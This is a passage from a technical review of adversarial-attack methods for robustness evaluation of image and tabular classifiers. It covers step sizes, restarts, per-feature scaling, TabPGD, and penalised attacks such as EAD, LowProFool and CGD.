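| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 31.5 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 30.9 |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
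| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| Restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On the first two models, any moderate step size would have led to much the same conclusion. On the last two, steps of 2ε worked best. A step of 2ε sends every feature with a non-zero derivative to one of its limits, so the attack jumps between corners of the box. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so badly that such jumps work better than increasing the loss gradually. They compare the jumps to an informed random search. Most of the models on which a fixed step beat Auto-PGD had defences of this kind.

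Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage. In their tests on seven CIFAR models, PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five. Croce and Hein had also tested one of those five models. With the same loss, budget and number of steps, Auto-PGD reduced that model's accuracy to 61.47% in the earlier test but only to 69.35% in the later one. A gap of nearly eight points suggests a fault in the later run, so these results are weak evidence against Auto-PGD. They do support the weaker claim that a fixed step of ε/4 is often reasonable.

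The exact positions of the checkpoints seem to matter little. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tuned the three constants that set these positions in a related attack. Across six settings, which placed the first checkpoint between 22% and 69% of the way through the run, each model's robust accuracy varied by at most 0.26 points.

### Planned schedules and tuning

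Some attacks reduce the step on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to the loss. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses sign steps that shrink along a cosine curve. In the usual form of this schedule, step t of T has size

αₜ = α₀(1 + cos(πt/T))/2, for t = 0, …, T − 1.

One of Tao and colleagues' variants divides the step size by √t instead. With any schedule, the steps must add up to at least ε to reach a limit from the centre, or 2ε to cross the interval. Ten cosine steps add up to 5.5 times the first one, and ten steps that shrink as 1/√t add up to about five times the first. An evaluator who replaces ten equal steps with either schedule therefore has to roughly double the first step to cover the same total distance.

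Another option is to try several step sizes. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs a ten-step ℓ2 attack with step size ε/4 and another with ε/10, adds a one-step attack, and keeps the strongest perturbation for each input. This takes about twice as much computation as using one step size but needs no tuning.

Evaluators who do tune should use separate data and give every attack the same opportunity to be tuned. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) follows both rules. For five-step PGD, it compares step sizes of ε/5, 2ε/5 and two fixed values on inputs excluded from the final test, and it tunes each attack separately. But it selects settings by the number of successful attacks per unit of time, which can favour a fast attack over a stronger one. *HO-FMN* (2024) automatically searches for FMN's loss function, optimiser and step schedule,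 but the search must be repeated for each new model.

### More steps or more starts

Once the steps are large enough to cover the box, adding more steps often changes little. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, *MemLoss* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500. Most successes come early; in Doldo and colleagues' tests, the attack needed no more than three steps for half of the images on which it could fool the model.

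Restarting the attack from another random point can find adversarial examples that earlier runs missed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested several defences on MNIST in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, allowing each pixel to change by up to 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. Two of the defences, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, add penalties on the model's scores during training. The table shows robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images.

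| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The usual setting, in the first column, lets a pixel move by 102 in total. That is enough to reach a limit from the centre of the interval but not to cross the interval, which is 153 wide. The second setting can cross it in four steps. It also uses five times as many steps as the first, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the step size and how much from the number of steps.

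The penalties gave the loss many local peaks, and for some images only a few starting points led to a high one. If one run fools the model with probability p, then r independent runs succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

If each start has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 5% with five starts and 63% with 100. Restarts therefore matter most when successful starting points are rare.

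The adversarially trained model also lost 4.7 points of accuracy when the attack used 10,000 starts instead of one. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that runs from many starts reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can change the label. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Attacking with 100 steps and no restarts changed the model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from 1,000 test images, and the choice of images alone could have shifted it by a point or two.

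An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time can use cycles to decide when to restart. Doldo and colleagues tried restarting from a new random point whenever the attack began to repeat, with a total of 500 steps per image. Compared with stopping at that point, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five of seven models and barely changed it on the other two.

One restart may be enough if the aim is only to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranked 20 models with one restart and again with five, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

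The evaluator should combine restarts separately for each input, counting an input as robust only if the model withstands every run. Using the lowest accuracy of any single run instead can miss failures. If two runs each fool the model on a different tenth of the inputs, accuracy is 90% in each run, but robust accuracy is 80%.

### Drawing a random start

For a box, the simplest random start draws each feature evenly from its own interval:

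xᵢ′ = lᵢ + r(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where r is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each feature. This works for unequal and one-sided intervals, and it leaves a fixed feature alone because its two limits are equal.

Image attacks often draw the starting change uniformly between −ε and ε and then clip the result to the valid range, as Durgule does. The starting points are then valid but unevenly distributed. For a pixel with brightness 0.95 and a budget of 0.1, a quarter of the starts land exactly on 1. For a black pixel, half land on the original value. Half also land on the original value for a keyword count that can only rise, if the attack draws from a symmetric interval and clips the decreases. Drawing directly between lᵢ and uᵢ avoids this.

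A random start can be further from the best point than the original input is. If a feature starts near one limit and its best value is at the other, it has to cross almost its whole interval, so the evaluator should allow for 2εᵢ/αᵢ steps. Including the original input among the starts is also sensible, since it adds only one run.

An evaluator comparing two attacks can give both the same random starts, as *Don't Waste the Noise* does where the methods allow it. Otherwise one attack may appear stronger only because it happened to get better starting points.

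### Returning the best point

The last point of a run may be worse than an earlier one. In the one-feature example, suppose the model makes a mistake only when δ is between 0.2 and 0.4. A ten-step run with steps of 0.25 visits 0.25 five times, but it ends at 0.5, so it counts as a failure.

Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last point even if the attack had found an adversarial example earlier. An attack can avoid this by checking the model's predicted label after every step and saving any point that the model gets wrong. If the evaluator needs only one adversarial example per input, the attack can stop at the first one.

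The attack should save a misclassified point over any correctly classified one, and use the loss only to choose between points of the same kind. This is because the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose that at one point a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, so it is right with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so it is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80.

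## Scaling the step feature by feature

A single step size suits images because most pixels have intervals of about the same width. In the credit-scoring example, the budgets are 50 for income, 4 for accounts and 0.1 for debt, so the largest is 500 times the smallest. With a step of 0.025, debt can reach its limit in four moves, but income needs 2,000. Raising the step to 12.5 lets income reach its limit in four moves, but accounts and debt then jump from one limit to the other whenever their derivatives change sign.

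Oversized steps are a problem when a feature's best value is inside its interval, because the feature keeps jumping past that value, as in the one-feature example in the previous section. They do no harm when the best value is at a limit, because clipping holds the feature there.

### Measuring each feature in units of its range

The remedy is to run the attack on rescaled features. If x⁰ is the original input and Rᵢ is the range of feature i, let

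zᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰)/Rᵢ.

When each feature's change from xᵢ⁰ is divided by its range Rᵢ, a value of 0.1 means the feature has risen by 10% of its range. The limits xᵢ⁰ ± εRᵢ become ±ε for every feature, so the box becomes a cube, except where the valid domain cuts part of it off.

An ordinary sign step in z moves every zᵢ by α. One unit of zᵢ is Rᵢ units of xᵢ, so the original feature moves by

αRᵢ · sign(gᵢ),

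where gᵢ is still the derivative with respect to xᵢ. For a raw step, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂zᵢ = Rᵢgᵢ. A raw step with multiplier η therefore moves zᵢ by ηRᵢgᵢ, and xᵢ by

ηRᵢ²gᵢ.

The range multiplies the step twice, once because the loss changes faster per unit of z and again when the step is converted back to x. The tanh change of variable also scaled the step twice. In practice, squaring the range is less extreme than it looks, because features with wide ranges tend to have small derivatives per unit. The lender's score has derivatives of 0.02 for income, −0.10 for accounts and −4 for debt. Multiplying these by the ranges of 500, 40 and 1 gives 10, −4 and −4.

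With scaled sign steps, every feature needs ε/α steps to reach a limit εRᵢ from its original value. The evaluator can choose α as for an image, for example ε/4, or shrink it during the run. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) describes an attack on tabular data that starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, much like Auto-PGD. Because the attack uses the same step size for every feature at any given time, it works best when the features already have comparable scales.

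A feature's range is the wrong scale for its step if the budgets are not a fixed share of the range. Suppose the attacker can move one feature by 2% of its range and another by 30%. Steps of 1% of the range would take the first feature to its limit in two steps and the second in 30. Half the width of the allowed interval, (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2, is a better scale. A feature whose interval has zero width should get no step, since dividing by the width would fail.

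### Five attacks on the credit model

The table compares five attacks on the refused applicant, whose score starts at −1.7. For simplicity, each attack raises the score instead of a loss, so the gradient never changes.

| Update | Steps | Income | Accounts | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps of 1 unit | 10 | 50 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Sign steps of 2% of each range | 5 | 90 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
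| Raw steps, η = 1 | 5 | 40.1 | 5.5 | 0.4 | −1.25 |
| Raw steps, η = 500 | 5 | 90 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Raw steps in z, η = 0.01 | 3 | 90 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With steps of 1 unit, debt reaches its limit on the first step and accounts after four, but income has risen by only 10 when the run ends. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the model had resisted the attack, although the box contains an input that the model approves. Each scaled step moves income by 10, accounts by 0.8 and debt by 0.02, so all three reach their useful limits on the fifth step.

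Raw steps with η = 1 do worse than either kind of sign step. Before clipping, each one lowers debt by 4, forty times its limit, and raises income by 0.02. Setting η = 500 gets income to its limit in five steps, but each step then lowers debt by 2,000 before clipping. Clipping makes this excess harmless here only because the model is linear and the best value of every feature is at a limit. Sign steps of 10 units would succeed for the same reason.

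Scaling also changes how far each feature moves relative to its limit. After two steps of 1 unit, debt has moved by its full limit, accounts by half of its limit and income by 4%. After two scaled steps, each has moved by 40% of its limit. An attack that stops at its first success therefore tends to produce large relative changes in features with narrow limits if the steps are unscaled, and more even changes if they are scaled.

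### Raw steps and curvature

For raw steps, a good scale depends on how sharply the loss curves as well as on the width of the interval. Take the loss

L = −½(x₁² + 100x₂²),

which is highest at (0, 0). Raw steps on x₂ overshoot by more each time unless η is below 0.02. At that setting, x₁ keeps at least 98% of its distance from the peak at every step, and over 80% after ten steps.

If x₁ has a range of 10 and x₂ a range of 1, rescaling gives both features the same curvature, and one step with η = 0.01 reaches the peak. If the ranges are swapped, rescaling raises the ratio between the curvatures from 100 to 10,000, which makes the problem worse. Scaling by range therefore helps raw steps when the loss varies by similar amounts across each feature's range. Sign steps do not have this problem, because their length does not depend on the gradient.

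Researchers in other fields choose the scale for its effect on curvature. *Scaled Projected-Directions Methods with Application to Transmission Tomography* (2020) deals with reconstructing the inside of an object from radiation that has passed through it, with limits on each variable. The goal is to find a scale that makes the problem well balanced and still allows a direct formula for the projection. When the region is a box, scaling each feature separately always allows such a formula, because the rescaled region is also a box.

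### Scaling that does not follow the intervals

Many attacks already use different step sizes for different features, most often because the inputs are standardised, but these sizes don't always match the features' intervals. A sign step of α on a standardised feature moves the original feature by α standard deviations. If income has a standard deviation of 50 and debt one of 0.2, the budgets in the credit example are 1 and 0.5 standard deviations. With α = 0.1, it takes ten steps to use up the income budget and five to use up the debt budget, a far smaller mismatch than in the original units.

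In tests on network traffic, Rajhans and Khawarev set both the budgets and the steps in standard deviations, so the two were already on the same scale. Their results show the effect of steps that are too short for every feature, but not of steps that suit only some features.

*AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (2019) attacks a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, and scales some changes by the feature's current value. The inputs include momentum and two direction coordinates, which have very different scales. The attack changes each momentum by a fraction ε of its value and each direction coordinate by ε. With ε = 0.01, a momentum of 50 changes by 0.5 and a direction coordinate by 0.01. Scaling by the current value suits quantities with proportional measurement errors, but it can never change a feature that starts at zero.

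The optimiser Adam scales each feature's step according to that feature's past derivatives. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that Adam consistently gave stronger attacks on image classifiers than sign steps did. The paper's Adam attacks used up to 200 steps and 20 random starts, while the sign attack listed alongside them used 20 steps, so the listed results do not separate the effect of Adam from that of a longer search.

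Adam does not correct for unequal intervals. When a feature's derivative stays constant, Adam moves that feature by almost exactly the chosen step size, however large or small the derivative is. In the credit example, Adam with a step size of 1 would fail in the same way as the 1-unit sign steps, so its steps also need the factor Rᵢ.

Sign steps also adjust to the derivatives, because they in effect multiply each gᵢ by α/|gᵢ|. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) argues against them because this multiplier grows without limit as the derivative approaches zero, as it does near a smooth peak. It proposes attacks in which each feature's multiplier can only shrink. With sign steps, though, the feature itself still moves by α even as its multiplier grows. Scaling α by the feature's range does not stop the feature from overshooting a peak, but it keeps the overshoot to a sensible share of that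 range.

Random step sizes do not solve the problem of unequal widths either. To explore more of the region, *WITCHcraft* (2019) draws a separate step size for each pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, and compares this with a fixed step of a. Every feature still moves by a on average, so income would need about as many steps as before to reach its limit.

### Scaled steps and projection

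Scaling each feature's step separately is safe to combine with clipping. Each feature moves in the direction of its own derivative, or stays still if a limit blocks it, so a small enough step cannot lower a smooth loss.

A step that mixes the gradient components of different features can lower the loss after clipping. Suppose an attack moves the first feature in proportion to g₁ − 0.9g₂ and the second in proportion to g₂ − 0.9g₁, perhaps because the two features rarely rise together in real data. If the gradient is (2, 1), the step is proportional to (1.1, −0.8). Away from the limits, this raises the loss at a rate of 2 × 1.1 − 0.8 = 1.4. But if the first feature is already at its upper limit, clipping cancels its move and leaves only the second feature's move of −0.8, which lowers the loss. A smaller step lowers the loss by less but never raises it.

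*Projected Newton-type Methods in Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Kim and Sra) describes this failure and a way to avoid it. When a feature is near a limit and the gradient pushes it towards that limit, the method scales that feature separately. It mixes only the remaining features. In the example, the second feature would then move up, as its derivative indicates.

An attack that scales each feature's step by its own positive factor and then clips the result to the allowed limits converges to a point where no small allowed move gives a first-order improvement. This guarantee assumes that the function is smooth and that the method reduces the size of the unclipped step until each step makes enough progress. It does not cover most attacks, because they use fixed sign steps on networks that are not smooth everywhere.

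For regions other than boxes, how the step is scaled can affect the result even when the loss is linear. Erdemir and colleagues give the features unequal budgets but leave the gradient step unscaled, then shrink the whole perturbation to fit. For example, an ellipse might let one feature move by up to 1 and another by up to 3, with a loss that rises by 1 per unit of either feature. Unscaled steps change both features equally, and shrinking preserves that ratio, so the attack ends at (0.95, 0.95) and raises the loss by 1.90. The best point is (0.32, 2.85), which raises the loss by 3.16.

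Multiplying the derivatives by the squares of the limits, 1 and 9, sends the step straight towards that point. Erdemir and colleagues' training attacks with unequal budgets were probably weaker than they could have been, although a real network's gradient changes during the attack, so the perturbation would not stay on one line.

### How TabPGD scales its steps

Ben-Tov and colleagues built scaled sign steps into TabPGD, the search stage of their CaFA attack. It works as follows:

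1. Start from a random point in the box with limits xᵢ⁰ ± εRᵢ.
2. Compute the gradient and move each numeric feature by αRᵢ · sign(gᵢ).
3. Round whole-number features. For each categorical feature, choose the category with the largest sum of gradients so far.
4. Clip each numeric feature to its valid domain and to its budget.
5. Stop if the model now makes a mistake, and otherwise return to step 2.

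CaFA is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies it to models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and mentions unequal feature ranges as one way tabular data differ from images.

In the main experiments, ε is 1/30, α is ε/100 and the attack takes up to 100 steps. An income with a range of 500 could therefore move by up to 16.7 either way, in steps of 0.167. The 100 steps cover at most 16.7, half the width of the interval, but a random start may be almost twice that far from the best limit. If the starts are spread evenly over the interval and the derivative never changes sign, half of them are too far away to reach that limit. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend dividing the budget by the number of steps, which gives the same total distance.

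TabPGD may have failed on some inputs because its steps covered too short a total distance. Before any repair of broken constraints, it fooled a standard neural network on 99.8% of inputs from the phishing data, 86.6% from the income data and 77.1% from the bank data. A run with α = ε/25 would help to show how many of the remaining bank customers it missed for this reason.

Rounding can cancel small steps. A count with a range of 600 would move by 0.2 per step, and rounding to the nearest whole number would return it to its previous value. TabPGD does change counts, though. In one example, it lengthened a web address from 112 characters to 113 and reduced the number of digits in it from 15 to 14. The random start may account for such changes, or the code may round differently from the description. Keeping an unrounded copy of each count between steps, and rounding only the version that goes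 to the model, is a simple safeguard.

### Does scaling make the attack more successful?

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared TabPGD with ordinary PGD, tuned to a budget of 100 and a step of 1 for every feature. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong and the altered input satisfied rules learned from the training data. The table gives this feasible success rate in percent, before and after a solver repaired inputs that violated the rules. "With freezing" means TabPGD was also set to change as few features as possible.

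| Data | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | PGD | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| | TabPGD | 54.7 | 82.5 |
| | TabPGD with freezing | 77.7 | 87.6 |
| Bank customers | PGD | 54.3 | 26.9 |
| | TabPGD | 66.9 | 88.5 |
| | TabPGD with freezing | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| Personal incomes | PGD | 24.5 | 51.2 |
| | TabPGD | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| | TabPGD with freezing | 79.9 | 83.2 |

TabPGD did better on all three datasets. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this mainly to how it handles different kinds of features, including how it sets the step size, and to needing fewer changes during repair. But the two attacks differ in much more than their steps. PGD had a far looser budget and did not keep categories valid or counts as whole numbers. Five of the ten features in the phishing data are categorical, and TabPGD does not use scaled steps for those.

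PGD scored low because most of its results broke the rules, not because it made poor progress up the loss. In related tests on the same three datasets, it fooled the network on every input before repair, more often than TabPGD did. On the phishing data, freezing raised TabPGD's rate before repair by 23 points with no change to the scaling rule, so other parts of the attack matter a lot.

None of these experiments changes only the step. A direct test would run TabPGD once with steps of αRᵢ and once with a single step size for all numeric features, keeping the box, random starts, number of steps and treatment of categories the same. It would tune α separately for each version on other data. The gap between the two versions should be widest when the intervals are very unequal and the run is short. In the credit example, the unscaled sign attack fails after ten steps but succeeds at the 46th,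 when income passes 85.

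## Adding penalties to make the change small or sparse

In the credit example, every successful attack so far moved income, accounts and debt all the way to their limits. A box doesn't favor smaller changes, because every point inside it is equally acceptable. An attacker who wants smaller changes, or changes to fewer features, can penalize every change by subtracting a term from the loss.

### A limit and a price

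The penalised attack solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λP(δ), subject to lᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ uᵢ,

where P(δ) measures the size of the perturbation and λ sets the price. The box can include the attacker's budgets, as before, or only the valid domain of each feature.

Two penalties are common. In both, gᵢ is the derivative of the loss for feature i.

- **Squared ℓ2 penalty.** P is the sum of the squared changes, so the derivative becomes gᵢ − 2λδᵢ. The pull back towards the original value grows with the change and fades near zero. This penalty shrinks large changes but rarely removes small ones.
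- **ℓ1 penalty.** P is the sum of the absolute changes, so the pull is always λ. Changing a feature pays only while |gᵢ| is greater than λ.

The refused loan applicant is again the example, with each change measured as a share of the feature's range. The score rises by 10 per unit of range in income and falls by 4 per unit in accounts or debt. The example assumes that the attack gains nothing from raising the score above 0. The table compares the best point in the 10% box with the points where the two penalised attacks, limited only by the valid domains, reach a score of 0.

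| Attack | Income | Accounts | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% box, no penalty | 90 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty | 104 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 125 | 6 | 0.50 |

The ℓ1 attack changes only income, because income raises the score most per unit of range. Both penalised attacks take income past 90, so neither result is valid under the 10% limits. A penalty discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out, so an evaluator with a fixed budget still needs the box constraint.

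If λ is too high, the attack stops before it succeeds. Here the attack can succeed with the squared penalty only when λ is below about 39, and with the ℓ1 penalty only when λ is below 10. With λ = 11, the ℓ1 attack doesn't change the input.

### Choosing the weight

The right weight differs between inputs, so some attacks search for it. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, use both penalties in their elastic-net attack, which minimises

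c·f(x + δ) + β·Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ²,

with every pixel between 0 and 1. The term f is zero once the model returns the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The evaluator fixes β, and the attack tries nine values of c for each image, with 1,000 steps for each value. With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's objective.

The next table shows the effect of β on MNIST digits, averaged over attacks targeting randomly chosen wrong labels. The attack succeeded every time in all three rows.

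| β | Sum of absolute changes | Straight-line length | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

A higher β reduced the total change by concentrating it in larger changes to individual pixels. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% because the search adjusted c and each pixel could take any valid value. An evaluator who allowed each pixel to change by only 0.3 would probably have to reject most of these examples.

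The choice between a limit and a penalty matters even more on ImageNet. Chen, Sharma and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images, targeting nine wrong labels for each. The three attacks below all succeeded every time. The first used the smallest per-pixel limit that worked for each image.

| Attack | Sum of absolute changes | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sign steps in a box | 864.2 | 0.010 |
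| Squared ℓ2 penalty | 232.2 | 0.030 |
| Both penalties, β = 0.001 | 40.9 | 0.293 |

### Turning small changes into zeros

Ordinary gradient steps handle the ℓ1 penalty badly. Its pull changes direction abruptly at zero, so a feature that should return to its original value keeps jumping across it. The elastic-net attack avoids this with soft-thresholding:

1. Take a raw gradient step on everything except the ℓ1 term.
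2. Reduce the size of every change by β, and set any change of β or less to exactly zero.
3. Clip the result to the box.

The second step is the same subtraction as in projection onto an ℓ1 ball, except that β is fixed in advance instead of depending on a total budget. With β = 0.05, three pixels might change as follows.

| Original value | After the gradient step | After shrinking | After clipping |
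|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The first pixel has changed by only 0.03, so it returns to its original value. Clipping alone would have left it at 0.53. The same procedure works with a separate interval for each feature, as long as each interval contains the original value. The threshold should then be a fraction of each feature's range.

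Soft-thresholding does not work well with sign steps. If the step size α is less than β, the threshold cancels the first step for every feature, so the attack never starts. If α is greater than β, every feature with a non-zero derivative changes, so the threshold does not select the important ones.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues also tried the full objective with the tanh change of variable, and found that β had almost no effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 lowered the sum of absolute changes only from 22.46 to 22.27. They attribute this to the change of variable, but the penalties in the two methods were not equally strong. Standard soft-thresholding subtracts the penalty weight multiplied by the step size, whereas their soft-thresholding formula subtracts β itself. At their initial step size of 0.01, subtracting β is equivalent to using an ℓ1 weight of 100β, which may explain much of the difference.

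### Penalising changes that people would notice

A penalty can also charge more for some features than for others. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a loan applicant who enters false information that an expert may check. The expert will look closely at income but probably not at the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore minimises

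L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂,

where t is the label the attacker wants and v ⊙ δ multiplies each change by the importance vᵢ of its feature. The attack takes raw gradient steps, clips each feature to its range in the data, and returns the successful point with the smallest weighted change.

In the credit example, giving income twice the weight of the other two features changes which attack reaches a score of 0 with the smallest penalty. Income rises to 77 instead of 104, and accounts and debt change more to compensate, falling to 1.2 and 0.38 respectively.

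Ballet and colleagues had no experts to ask, so they based vᵢ on the absolute correlation between feature i and the correct label. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest unweighted ℓ2 change by repeatedly stepping to the decision boundary of a linear approximation of the model. Each test used 250 examples.

| Data | Attack | Success rate (%) | Average change | Average weighted change |
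|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | LowProFool | 94.0 | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| | DeepFool | 100 | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | LowProFool | 85.6 | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| | DeepFool | 99.6 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Australian credit | LowProFool | 96.8 | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| | DeepFool | 100 | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | LowProFool | 94.4 | 0.124 | 0.014 |
| | DeepFool | 99.6 | 0.107 | 0.024 |

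LowProFool made larger changes overall but put them in features with low weights. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the inputs on which LowProFool failed, which were probably harder. Ballet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. First, the smallest change that produces a different label sometimes involves heavily weighted features. Second, they chose a single λ for each dataset, using only 50 examples, so it may not suit every input.

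The weighted change is also the quantity that LowProFool minimises, so a low value doesn't show that a person would miss the changes. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) used several other measures on five datasets. Attacks without a hard limit were generally harder to notice than PGD, but LowProFool was the worst of the three tested. Like PGD, LowProFool tended to make relatively large changes to features whose values vary little in the data. Weights based on correlation don't account for that variation.

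Other methods let important features change more. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes FIGA, which changes the most influential features and does not need access to the model's parameters. This suits an attacker who wants a large effect from a few changes and does not expect anyone to check them. Erdemir and colleagues' correlation weights also favour important features, but they are used to train a defence. LowProFool's weights suit a narrower question, whether an attacker could get past a human checker, so a model that resists LowProFool may still fail when the attacker is free to change an important feature such as income.

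### Putting the limit into the loss

A penalty can also replace projection during the search. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, object that PGD computes its gradient as if there were no limits and then clips the result. The gradient may keep moving the search towards points outside the box when the successful points inside the box lie in another direction. Their attack, CGD, can leave the box during the search but incurs a penalty when it does.

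For each feature, the overrun oᵢ is the distance by which it has passed its limit, or zero if it is within its interval. The attack minimises

w·L_cls + (1 − w)·Σoᵢ²,

where L_cls measures how far the model is from returning the chosen wrong label. Unlike the penalties above, this one is zero everywhere inside the box, so it does not favour small changes. If a feature is 0.03 past its limit, its term is 0.0009, and the pull back is proportional to the overrun.

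The attack gradually makes leaving the box more expensive:

1. Start from a random point and take one sign step of size ε.
2. Take further steps with the optimiser Adam, without clipping.
3. If any feature's overrun exceeds a threshold, halve w, which gives the penalty more weight.
4. Halve the threshold every 15 steps.
5. After each step, round a copy of the image to valid pixel values and clip it to the box. Stop if the model gives this copy the chosen label.

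The last step ensures that every reported success satisfies the hard limit. The shrinking threshold resembles the shrinking balls of ℓ1-APGD.

Lin and colleagues also introduced a loss that lowers the scores of all labels scoring above the target. An earlier loss lowered only the highest competing score, so two competing labels could alternate as the highest without the target ever overtaking them. They tested the two changes on seven CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models, all adversarially trained, with 100 steps per attack.

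| Change | Increase in adversarial examples found |
|---|---|
| New loss in Auto-PGD, compared with older losses | 0.5 to 12.3% |
| CGD, compared with Auto-PGD using the new loss | 0.3 to 1.3% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss. CGD's further gain was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests, and CGD took 11% to 19% less time. The gain may not come entirely from the penalty, because CGD also uses Adam instead of sign steps, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each model, from 1.5ε to 8ε, while Auto-PGD had no such tuning.

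The gain is unsurprisingly small, because clipped steps in a box do not undo progress on a smooth loss if they are small enough. CGD helps more when the best route runs outside the box. With the same loss on one CIFAR-10 model, CGD found an average of 199 adversarial examples per 10,000 attempts that Auto-PGD missed, but missed 165 that Auto-PGD found. An evaluator would therefore gain more from running both than from replacing one with the other.

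### Freezing features that contribute little

Another way to change fewer features is to run the attack, freeze the feature that contributes least, and run it again. Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted this idea from a sparse attack by Carlini and Wagner. After each run of TabPGD, CaFA gives every feature the score

pᵢ = gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ.

The feature with the lowest score keeps its original value in all later runs. If a group of inputs encodes one categorical feature, the attack adds up their scores and treats the group as a single feature. It stops when it can make no further improvement, or after 30 runs at most.

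Freezing reduced the number of changed features by up to half compared with TabPGD alone. On average, the successful attacks that satisfied the data's rules changed 15% to 30% of the features, or about two to four in datasets with 10 to 13 features. Changing fewer features also made the work easier when Ben-Tov and colleagues altered real phishing pages by hand to match the attack's output.

The units of gᵢ matter when computing the score. The product gᵢδᵢ already estimates the loss the attack would give up by restoring feature i. If gᵢ is measured per original unit, dividing by the range makes features with wide ranges look unimportant. This would happen in the credit example if the limits were 20% of each range and the attack went to the best point in the box.

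| Feature | Change | Gain in score, gᵢδᵢ | gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +100 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Accounts | −6 | 0.6 | 0.015 |
| Debt | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The applicant needs a gain of more than 1.7. Ranking by gᵢδᵢ freezes accounts and then debt, and income alone is still enough for approval. Ranking by gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ freezes income first, and the next run fails because the remaining features can add at most 1.4. Dividing by Rᵢ is correct if gᵢ is the derivative with respect to the feature rescaled by its range, since δᵢ/Rᵢ is then the change on the same scale. Ben-Tov and colleagues' standard networks take normalised inputs, so their code may use derivatives on roughly that scale.

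Even with consistent units, the estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation behind it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared such estimates with the true effect of restoring single pixels. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.63 to 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. On seven of twelve CIFAR-10 models it was at most 0.25, and on two models trained against sparse attacks it was negative. The attacks in that comparison could set a pixel to any value. CaFA makes only small changes to numeric features, so its estimates should be more reliable. With only a dozen features, an evaluator can also restore each one in turn and measure the loss directly.

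### Counting the changed features directly

The number of changed features, often called the ℓ0 norm, has no useful gradient. A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 0.9, so making a change slightly smaller doesn't affect the count. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the smooth function

Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

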